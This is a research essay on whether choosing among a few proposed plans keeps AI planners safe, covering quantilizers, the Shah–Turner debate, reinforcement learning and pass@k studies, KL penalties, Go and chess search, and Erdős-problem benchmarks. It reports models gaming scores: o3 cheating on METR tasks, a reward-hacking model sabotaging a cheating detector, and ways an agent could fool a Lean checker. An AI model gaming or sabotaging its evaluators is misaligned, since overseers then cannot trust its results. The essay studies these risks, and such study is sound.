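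Any one human plan usually does limited harm too, but often only because the planner lacked the means to do more. Human plans have not killed everyone so far, but this is weak evidence about what the same kinds of plan would do if a much more capable system carried them out.

### Asking for an extraordinary result

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn examines what happens when someone wants more than ordinary human plans. He supposes that a developer prompts a language model trained on human text to continue as a good person describing how they would accomplish some task. This can go wrong, because the model might write as someone who sincerely but wrongly believes they are good. If all goes well, the plan is about as capable as a random good person's. Such a plan is very unlikely to lead to world takeover, but it is also very unlikely to solve an open problem in quantum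 chemistry.

The obvious remedy is to ask for a good and extremely capable person. Jermyn thinks this could bring out the best human performance but would also make a bad outcome more likely. For instance, the model might write as a biologist whose useful new technology also makes engineered pandemics easier. Drawing many samples and keeping the best strengthens both effects. The chosen text might then imitate a biologist more brilliant than any now alive, an extremely capable living one having the best insight of their life, or a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. Models can learn to imitate such an AI because their training text includes plenty of fiction about scheming machines.

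The effect follows from Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

P(author | result) = P(author) · P(result | author) / P(result).

Suppose a prompt asks for a report of an extraordinary scientific result. A kind of author that is rare overall will be common among people who write such reports if that kind is much more likely than others to describe such a result.

| Kind of author | Share of all research reports | Chance that a report describes such a result | Share of reports that describe one |
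| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest researcher | 99.9 percent | 1 in 100,000 | 49 percent |
| Fraudulent researcher | 0.1 percent | 1 in 100 | 49 percent |
| Deceptive AI | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 | 2.4 percent |

Asking for the extraordinary result makes fraud almost 500 times more likely and the deceptive AI 24,000 times more likely, even if the planner generates only one report. Only about one report in 49,000 describes such a result, so the prompt moves the distribution by 10.8 nats, about as much as choosing the best of 130,000 reports. Counting the candidates on the list would miss all of this pressure. The factor-n bound still holds, but p is now the chance of an exploiting plan given the prompt, which can be far higher than its chance in ordinary text.

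Repeating the experiments would expose most of the frauds. If the results of the honest researchers and the deceptive AI hold up, the honest researchers' share rises to 95 percent, but the AI's share also doubles to nearly 5 percent. Checking that a plan works does not reveal whether it has another purpose. With real models, the shift could be smaller or larger, because a prompt doesn't condition a model exactly. For example, a model asked to write as a genius might instead write as an average person who boasts.

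Jermyn concludes that making the model more powerful by either method weakens the assurance that came from staying close to normal human actions. Quantilizing doesn't escape this trade-off, and its guarantee is only as good as the distribution it starts from. One reader replied that quantilizers were only supposed to be safer than systems that don't imitate people at all, not to make such models safer. The reader also worried less about the statistical trade-off than about the chance that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with.

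Another reader suggested asking only for the work of a pretty good biologist and training the model on its own output, so that the work it produces as "pretty good" gradually improves. The model would never have to imitate someone extraordinary. Jermyn thought this somewhat better than asking for superhuman work directly, but found it quite plausible that a series of small improvements could lead from an average human to a very dangerous system.

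## Does a short list help if training has already optimized the proposer?

Before releasing a language model that has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training method adjusts the model so that it produces more attempts like the high-scoring ones. This training also selects by score, and it does so before the planner has written down any candidates. Suppose the woman with the budget had for years won a small prize every time her twelve-month tally went up. Putting off bills until month thirteen might now be the first idea that occurs to her, and the other two on her list might be variations on it.

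### Shah's objection and Turner's reply

In a comment on Turner's essay about planning, Shah wrote that choosing among two or three plans doesn't in itself make a system safer. Those plans are presumably not random, so one has to ask how the system came up with them. He reasoned that an AI system, however it works inside, can only do useful work if some process has selected its plans very strongly. If that process selects for something slightly different from what people want, the results will be bad.

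Shah then considered several reasons why the few plans might still be safe. The system could stick to plans similar to ones that people or AI systems have already tried, whose results are known. He thought this would help in the medium term, but people would eventually want very novel plans, and the original problem would return. The plans could come from a safe subset of all plans, but then someone has to define the subset and explain why the system would stay inside it. Good values could guide the choice of plans, but training might have instilled subtly wrong ones. Finally, the plans might be safe because nothing has selected them strongly, but in that case he expected the system not to be very capable.

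In his reply, Turner defined a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. On this view, a value for diamonds directs the system's planning and use of its knowledge, and no part of the system searches for inputs that would make that value respond too strongly. Turner also thought that values could be quite flawed without causing a disaster. He imagined having a value that took over all his decisions whenever he saw one particular QR code and did nothing otherwise, and thought his life would probably turn out much the same.

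Shah answered that if values direct the search, wrong ones will direct it too. Wrong values could arise even if the overseer never mistook a picture for a diamond. A system might be rewarded for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" because that thought did lead to diamonds, and later fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner's essay had described a child whose mother raises him to care about working hard. Shah asked why the child wouldn't come to value difficult work for its own sake and sign up for harder and harder courses while his grades got worse.

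Another commenter said the two were discussing different problems, one about how a system thinks once training has gone as planned and the other about how to get training to go as planned. A system that aims at high ratings from a grader will try to fool the grader even if training gave it exactly the goal its designers intended, whereas a system that values diamonds will make diamonds. The commenter thought both designs face the same difficulty in training. Shah agreed that the designs differ but wanted to judge the whole process, including the people doing the training.

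Turner's argument explains why a system with good values wouldn't look for its evaluator's errors, but it gives no reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce good values. A short list can't provide one either, because a system with wrong values would fill the list with plans that serve those values.

### How training and selection multiply

The factor-n bound compares the chosen plan with what the proposer produces. To compare it with what people would produce, one also has to include the effect of training on the proposer. For any plan or group of plans,

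P(planner chooses it) / P(people produce it) ≤ n × P(proposer produces it) / P(people produce it).

Suppose that one in a million of the plans people would think of is an exploiting plan, and that a model trained only on human text proposes exploiting plans at the same rate. Suppose also that reinforcement learning raises the rate to one in a hundred. If the planner scores three candidates and exploiting plans outscore all others, it chooses an exploiting plan with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. With the model from before reinforcement learning, the planner would have to score about 30,000 candidates to run the same risk. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of training.

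| Share of proposals that exploit the evaluator, after training | Chance that best-of-3 chooses one | Candidates needed for the same chance without that training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million (no change) | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 percent | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 27 percent | 316,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 87.5 percent | 2.1 million |

Shortening the list does little to offset the risk added by training. Going from three candidates to one cuts the risk to a third, but training has already multiplied it by 10,000. A planner that acted on the first plan it generated would still exploit the evaluator in one out of a hundred decisions.

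Training can also make exploiting plans rarer. If the checker catches most of the fraud that a model picked up from human text, reinforcement learning might reduce it from one proposal in 50 to one in 5,000, and best-of-3 would then choose a fraudulent plan at most 0.06 percent of the time. Whether training makes exploits rarer or more common depends on whether the checker penalizes or rewards them. A plan that fooled the checker during training may score badly in planning if the evaluator makes different mistakes. But if the checker and evaluator are the same model, or learned from the same data, training will have made the proposer especially good at producing plans that the evaluator overrates.

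### Does reinforcement learning add anything the model couldn't already do?

Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, a trained model's plans are ones that a model of human text might well have written, which would give some support to premise 3. The usual test gives each model many attempts at each problem and measures *pass@k*, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. A high pass@1 means the model usually succeeds, and a high pass@256 means it succeeds at least occasionally on most problems.

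Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, the largest starting model was ahead by about 9 percent at 128 attempts. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

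With so many attempts, a model could hit the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems each model had solved. The starting model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning. The researchers also found that the starting model gave high probability to the reasoning the trained model wrote. They concluded that the starting model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve.

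The 2025 paper introducing ProRL, a training method from NVIDIA, disagreed. It argued that a model trained for long enough, with measures to keep it exploring, can solve problems that the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on ProRL, tested two versions of the ProRL model in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave the models up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks and recorded which questions each could solve at least once.

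Of about 3,400 questions, the later ProRL version solved 48 that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts may or may not succeed in a given test, but chance alone is unlikely to produce so many more losses than gains. ProRL's main benefit was reliability. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the ProRL version succeeded on 96 percent of single attempts, compared with 12 percent for the starting model, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On a few kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead at every number of attempts tested, so its developers' claim holds for those puzzles.

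Mathematics may be an unfair test, because models are trained on so much of it before any reinforcement learning. Using tools over many steps is much less common in human text, so one might expect models to learn it only through later training. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 pairs of models, before and after such training, on three sets of tool-use tasks. They gave the earlier versions simple instructions and a forgiving interface. On a simulated shopping site, the largest Gemma model completed over 85 percent of tasks at least once in 128 attempts before the training and 56 percent after it. The earlier version of that model caught up with the later one after about three attempts, but the earlier version of the smallest Gemma model still hadn't caught up after 128.

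These were finished commercial models whose makers don't fully disclose how they trained them, so reinforcement learning may not be responsible for the whole effect. The share of shopping tasks in which the largest Gemma model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others fell from 87.6 percent before the training to 30 percent afterwards. The share it completed every time rose from zero to 26 percent, and the share it never completed rose from 12 to 44 percent.

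This changes the arithmetic for a short list, because the 3 percent figure assumed that each proposal carried the same 1 percent risk in every decision. Training might instead leave a model that always proposes an exploiting plan on one task in a hundred and never does so on the others. The planner would then exploit the evaluator on 1 percent of tasks, whatever the length of its list. That is lower than 3 percent, but on those tasks even a perfect evaluator couldn't help, because every plan on the list would be an exploiting one. A list could also look more varied than it is. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL made the model less predictable from word to word even as its final answers became more alike.

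### How training can make a rare plan common

A model can only learn from attempts it makes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this limits GRPO, a common method that compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the model gets no signal about what to do differently. In the paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points.

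The same obstacle protects against rare exploits. In the runs Yue and colleagues used to compare training methods, each training step included eight attempts at each of 128 problems, or 1,024 attempts in total. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance on every attempt would turn up about once in a thousand steps, and one success might not be enough for the model to learn it. So training does not easily raise a plan's chance from one in a million to one in a hundred if the plan is rewarded only as a whole.

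Training that rewards individual steps can make a model much more likely to solve a whole problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, point out that if a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24 percent of the time. If it gets each step right 70 percent of the time, that figure rises to 17 percent. They trained models only on single operations in four unfamiliar systems of algebra, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain correlated with the product of the success rates for its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

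Suppose an exploiting plan has twelve steps, each of which the model would choose 32 percent of the time. The model produces the whole plan about once in a million attempts. If training makes each step 68 percent likely, it produces the plan about once in a hundred. This can happen without anyone rewarding the exploit, if every step is also useful in honest work and the model learns to take it more often in the situations where the plan uses it. Usually the model won't learn this for all twelve steps, since a step that is useful in one setting may be pointless in another.

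Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, watched a model combine steps in this way. They taught a small network to rewrite strings of letters by applying one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter within a limit on how much it could write. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded that limit. Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

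The network had learned to merge rules. Given one rule that turns "ae" into "c" and another that turns "bc" into "a", it began to turn "bae" into "a" directly. The researchers had generated all of its earlier training data, so they knew it had never seen a merged step there. Merged steps were rare at first and overtook single-rule steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training. The researchers got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logical circuits.

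Two other 2026 results suggest that the starting point matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started from a model trained only to predict text. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. (Thirty-two attempts is fairly few, and in some of Yue and colleagues' tests the starting model needed more than that to catch up.) In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues had a teacher supply worked solutions to just twenty problems, chosen from those at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, and then applied reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models.

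These findings conflict less than they seem to. When a model can already solve a problem in many ways, reinforcement learning mostly narrows the range of solutions it proposes. It can widen that range when the model has the parts of a solution but rarely combines them. Outside help, such as worked solutions, also widens the range. But if those solutions come from a model that has itself been trained with reinforcement learning, learning from them moves the proposer further from human text.

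Whether an ability counts as new also depends on the number of attempts. Wu and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so training can never produce one that was strictly impossible before. Even their largest test, with 16,384 attempts, would find a one-in-a-million plan less than 2 percent of the time. If training made that plan 10,000 times more likely, it would look like a new ability. A finding that training only made existing behaviour more frequent is therefore not reassuring by itself. If training raises a plan from one proposal in a thousand to one in three, the plan becomes about 333 times more likely, and choosing among three candidates can at most triple its probability again.

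### How often do trained models game the score?

Most of these studies counted correct solutions, so they give little evidence of how often training favours exploits. Abdulsalam and colleagues come closest to measuring this, because their checker looked only at the format and the final letter, so the network could break the rules along the way and still earn the reward. The network picked up many invalid steps when trained only to imitate its own successful attempts, but used few of them when trained with reinforcement learning.

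They trace the difference to failed attempts. Imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including steps that did nothing useful. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, and invalid steps were common among the failures. This advantage of reinforcement learning depends on rule-breaking being an unreliable way to earn the reward. If breaking the rules nearly always worked, it would be more common among the successes, and GRPO would reinforce it.

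Larger models do learn tricks that work. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30 percent) at a set of AI research tasks. In a broader set of tasks, it had cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. One likely reason is that in the research tasks the model could see exactly how its work would be scored. If a planner picked the best of three attempts, and cheating always scored highest, the cheating rate on those tasks would rise from 30 to 66 percent. METR's counts don't show how much of the cheating came from reinforcement learning, because nobody outside OpenAI could run the same tasks on a version of o3 from before that training.

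The problem was still there a year later. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated, so the model must have cheated fairly often on the tasks that decide the estimate.

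In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers followed the process during training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where they knew cheating would work. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to behave worse in unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the bad behavior from spreading beyond it, although the model still cheated there.

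The documents made the experiment somewhat artificial, since they raised the chance that the model would try the trick. But ordinary human text also describes plenty of ways to cheat, and the tasks came from Anthropic's own training of commercial models. The results fit Shah's side of the exchange better than Turner's. The model did not need to compare a long list of plans. Training on a flawed score changed what it proposed and, judging by the other tests, probably some of what it was aiming for.

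These rates come from tasks with a visible target and an automatic score. A model giving advice on a household budget has no scoring code to attack and might rarely propose anything similar. The rates also describe what models did rather than what they proposed, and a model may have thought of an exploit and rejected it.

### Would a penalty for drift keep the proposer anchored?

One reply to all this is that developers can hold the model back by penalising KL divergence from its starting version. With a penalty of strength λ, the distribution that achieves the best trade-off is

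P(plan after training) ∝ P(plan before training) × exp(score / λ).

Under this formula, two plans with the same score keep their original odds. If honest solutions start out a thousand times more common than exploits, and both earn full marks, honest solutions remain a thousand times more common. Exploits become a problem when they score higher than honest work, as on a task the model can't yet do properly. If ordinary plans score 0 and the exploit scores 1, the exploit's odds relative to them rise by a factor of exp(1/λ). A λ of about 0.11 allows a 10,000-fold increase. Keeping the increase below tenfold takes a λ of at least about 0.43, but that puts the same limit on a good plan that scores 1, so the model learns very little.

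In practice, developers often use weak penalties or none. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their main comparison of methods, as some well-known training recipes do, to avoid holding back learning. When they tried one with a strength of 0.001, the model did about as well on single attempts as it had without the penalty and much worse with 128 attempts. At that strength, the formula would allow an increase by a factor of exp(1000), which is effectively no limit, though the comparison is rough because their training method rescales scores. The penalty failed to preserve the starting model's range in this test, but a single test doesn't show what a strong penalty would do.

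ProRL also used a KL penalty, but its developers reset the reference model from time to time. After a reset, the penalty only measures change from the new reference model, which has already drifted from the original. If each stage of training can make an exploit ten times as likely, four stages can make it 10,000 times as likely, even though the penalty never measures more than one stage of change.

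A more basic problem with using KL divergence for this purpose is that it can stay small while exploiting plans become far more common. Suppose training raises exploiting plans from one in a million to one in a hundred and leaves the proportions among all other plans unchanged. The KL divergence from the starting model is then only 0.08 nats, because KL divergence is an average over plans and exploiting plans are still only 1 percent of the total. Choosing the better of two plans produces a divergence of 0.19 nats, so a penalty that allows even that much useful change also allows a 10,000-fold increase in exploits.

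A direct cap on how much more likely any plan can become would avoid the averaging. If training could make no plan more than 100 times as likely, and the list had three plans, no plan could become more than 300 times as likely as it was in the starting model. A one-in-a-million exploit would stay below one in 3,000. But developers can only compute these ratios for exact wordings. If training makes each word of a thousand-word plan just 1 percent more likely, the whole plan becomes about 21,000 times as likely, and the cap would forbid this even if only the style had changed. To cap plans instead of wordings, developers would have to decide which texts amount to the same plan, and they could only do that for exploits if they could recognise exploits.

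Turner did not rely on this kind of anchor. When a reader suggested that his proposal amounted to keeping plans close to some starting distribution, he replied that distance didn't seem the natural way to describe the proposal. He thought an agent with the values he had in mind might also consider some wildly impressive plans. In his view, safety depended on what the agent valued, which a penalty for drift doesn't measure.

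## Do capability gains come from wider search or from better proposals?

Developers can make a planner more capable by having it score more candidates or by training its proposer until its first few proposals are better. Scoring more candidates lengthens the list, which undermines premise 1. A better proposer can keep the list short, but its proposals may improve by moving away from human examples, which undermines premise 3. Board games provide the clearest evidence of what each method contributes, because researchers have tested similar programs with and without search, and with and without human games to learn from.

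### Go with and without human examples

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every line of play. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo narrowed the search. DeepMind trained the program's proposer on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the expert's move 57 percent of the time. DeepMind then improved a copy of the proposer by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and used 30 million positions from its games to train an evaluator that predicts who will win. AlphaGo's tree search mostly explored moves that the original proposer rated likely or that had led to good positions so far.

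Without search, the copy of the network trained further by self-play won more than 80 percent of its games against the human-trained original. Yet AlphaGo played better when the human-trained network proposed its moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that people pick a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A program that searches widely can use this variety because the search tests which moves are good.

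A later version with a similar design beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. Google put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, a figure that presumably came from a network trained on human games. A planner that considered only three moves drawn from such a network would have considered this one about once in 3,300 tries.

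AlphaGo could find the move because it examined so many positions. Its search, like AlphaZero's, is slow to try improbable moves, but if all moves look equally good, a one-in-10,000 move still gets its first visit after about 10,000 positions. Anchoring the proposer to human play therefore delays such a discovery but doesn't prevent it. AlphaGo won that game, so there is no reason to think the move exploited its evaluator. But the same search could have reached an equally improbable exploit if the evaluator had overrated one. (People also find improbable moves. Google gave the same odds for the move that led to Lee's win in the fourth game.)

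*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Before each move of a practice game, it ran a search of 1,600 simulations guided by its network. Training then adjusted the network's move probabilities toward the share of visits each move had received in the search, and its evaluations toward the results of the games. The improved network made the next searches stronger, and those gave it better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million practice games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

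The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero, whose proposals were less human-like, was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use and later favored variations they hadn't known.

DeepMind later trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and compared its Elo rating with those of its predecessors. A player with a 200-point Elo lead wins about 75 percent of games.

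| Program | Learned from human games? | Searches during play? | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, 2015 version | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's rating was 2,130 Elo points lower without search. AlphaGo Master, which had much the same design but also used human data, was only 327 points weaker than AlphaGo Zero, so doing without human data mattered far less than searching. More search during play can't explain AlphaGo Zero's improvement over the version that beat Lee Sedol, because that version used more hardware. Better networks explain much of the improvement, since two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points in separate tests.

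The network's own strength also came from search. If practice games averaged 200 moves, the program ran about 1.6 trillion simulations in its first three days of training.

### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play chess without searching through sequences of moves. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move (about 30 in an average position) and plays the move with the highest estimate. On Lichess it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people, but only 2299 against other programs.

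The network learned its estimates from Stockfish, which does search. The researchers took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move, for a total of 15.3 billion moves. One copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years for this. Because the network learned from Stockfish's evaluations, its choice of moves is closer to an engine's than to a person's, even though the positions came from human games.

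Shah's objection was about cases like this, where the network can choose well without searching because another program did the searching beforehand. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer Leela network that also plays at grandmaster level without search. Leela's networks learn from self-play guided by tree search.

Search during play still helps. In a tournament Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, their network was rated 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish it had learned from. Leela's rating rose from 2292 to 2858 when it could run 400 simulations per move, and AlphaZero's rose from 1777 to 2470. The strongest engines in April 2026 almost certainly owed part of their lead to search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, though these aren't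 comparable with the tournament ratings.

### How much training replaces how much search?

Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, then had them play with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. On the largest board, a tenfold increase in training computation allowed about a fifteenfold cut in search computation with no loss of strength. At that rate, cutting the search from 512 positions to one would take about 200 times as much training.

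Developers pay for training once but for search at every decision. Let T be the cost of training, s the cost of one search, and D the number of decisions the program will make. The total cost is T + D·s. If Jones's rate holds throughout, s falls in proportion to 1/T^1.18 for a fixed playing strength, because 10^1.18 is about 15. The cheapest combination is then

T = 1.18 × D·s,

which means spending slightly more on training than on all the searches put together. If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, the developer should spend about eight times as much on training and cut each search to about a twelfth of its former size. For a program with many users, cost therefore favours short lists, but from a proposer that training has optimized more heavily. The rate comes from one small game, though, and a developer who wants greater strength can increase both.

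Jones also found that a Hex program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two-thirds of the time. The same thing happens in a game where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins, since every draw is equally likely to be the highest. In this model, a player needs nine times the opponent's computation to win 90 percent of games and 99 times to win 99 percent. Jones says the match with Hex may be a coincidence, but the model shows why gains from breadth grow slowly. Each new draw is less likely than the last to beat all the earlier ones.

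### What games provide

Wider search and better proposals are both easier to achieve in games than in most of life. The rules of a game specify every legal move, let a program simulate any sequence of moves exactly, and determine who won. AlphaGo Zero could therefore check its judgement against the results of millions of games within days. The woman with the budget has no complete list of ways to save money, and she will have to wait a year to find out how renting out the room went. A system that practised on household budgets would have to learn from predictions of what tenants and employers do, and it would learn the mistakes in those predictions too.

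Abandoning human examples is also less dangerous in Go than in budgeting, because a move that no human would play can affect only the result of the game. People planning a budget usually respect many unwritten conditions, such as not frightening the tenant. Training a proposer only on the twelve-month tally would not teach it to respect them.

Mathematics and programming fall in between. Neither has a convenient list of moves, but a computer can run a program against tests or check a formal proof. Much of the research on wide search with language models has been in these two fields.

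### Sampling, evolving and dividing the work

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts, rises with k. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one model solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent.

Additional attempts help less and less because problems vary in difficulty. The first few attempts solve the easy ones, leaving problems where an attempt succeeds one time in hundreds or thousands, or never. If each attempt had a 15.9 percent chance on every problem, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Brown and colleagues found that the share solved often rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. Going from 1 to 250 attempts takes about eight doublings, and the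 model gained about 5 percentage points per doubling. At that pace, the next 5 points would take another 250 attempts, and the 5 after that another 500.

Counting a model's attempts leaves out any search within a single attempt. Sriraman and Block distinguish parallel scaling, in which a model produces many answers, from serial scaling, in which it produces one much longer answer and can try plans and abandon them along the way.

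In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system puts high-scoring versions into later prompts. As with other evolutionary searches, the factor-n bound doesn't apply. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. In its developers' tests, results got worse when they removed the evolutionary step and also when they used only a smaller language model, so both the search and the proposer mattered.

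Other systems run several agents at once. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead model directing several helpers did 90 percent better than a single agent on its internal research tests, while using far more computation. But the helpers mostly looked for different pieces of information, so adding more of them produces more results but not necessarily more competing plans for an evaluator to choose among.

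### Sixty-eight open problems

An unusually well-documented comparison of wider search and better proposals in language models comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing them, picked 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult, all open in August 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI gave these 68 to five AI models, and Adamczewski and Bloom report the results in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

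A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Epoch had underestimated Astra's prices and let it spend nearly twice the intended amount, but counted only solutions that cost less than $300. Since the counted budget and the tools were the same for all five models, Astra's advantage came mainly from the model itself. But a single attempt can include many proposals. Astra worked for 15 or 16 hours on each of its solutions and could try many arguments in that time.

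Epoch also ran additional attempts with Astra, less systematically and often with larger budgets. Including these, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending about eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions, five instead of two. Including failed attempts, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each.

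Breadth made a difference only on the three problems that Astra solved some of the time. It wasn't needed for problems 74 and 126, which Astra solved on every attempt. Astra failed all 172 attempts at the other 56 problems, which suggests that its average chance of success on them was below 2 percent per attempt. A few failures on one of these problems aren't enough to tell whether Astra's chance of solving it is 1 percent or zero. If the chance is 1 percent rather than zero, a hundred attempts would find a solution 63 percent of the time, at a cost of up to $30,000 with the standard budget.

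Some solutions to the same problem also shared an argument. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, the four proofs of problem 126 contained three, and the two disproofs of problem 1 contained one.

These results were soon out of date. By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of those solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The newer total doesn't show how much of the progress came from better proposals and how much from more attempts.

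### Why the checker decides whether breadth pays

Astra could fail 172 times without doing any harm beyond the expense, because Lean rejected its failures. With a less reliable checker, more attempts also produce more wrong answers that pass. Suppose a proposal is good with probability p, the checker accepts every good one, and it wrongly accepts a bad one with probability f. The share of accepted proposals that are good is

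p / (p + f·(1 − p)).

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula, so although a longer search makes the checker more likely to accept something, it doesn't make an accepted proposal more likely to be good. The table gives the number of proposals a planner needs for a 95 percent chance of finding a good one, and the largest share of bad proposals the checker can accept if nine in ten accepted proposals are to be good.

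| Share of proposals that are good | Proposals needed | Wrong acceptances allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 81 bad proposals |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 in 9 million |

An adviser who wrongly approves one bad business plan in a hundred would be very useful when a third of the plans are good. The same adviser would be nearly useless for finding a one-in-a-million plan, because they would approve about 10,000 bad plans for every good one.

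Lean is reliable enough for very long searches, but only after considerable work to close loopholes. An agent could prove a statement that only resembles the problem, redefine a term so that the problem becomes trivial, assume the result as an axiom, or run code that tampers with the verdict. Each of these would be an evaluator-exploiting plan if the checker allowed it. Epoch used Comparator, a checker designed to withstand submitters who try to cheat. It compiles each submission in isolation, compares its statement with a trusted copy, and rechecks the whole proof from scratch.

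Even then, the formal statement may not capture what mathematicians meant. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes of an earlier set of OpenAI proofs that a mathematician still has to compare the statement with the open problem and judge whether the result matters. An earlier project ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. One of these problems used the word "density" without specifying which kind. The agent disproved the claim under one reading and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

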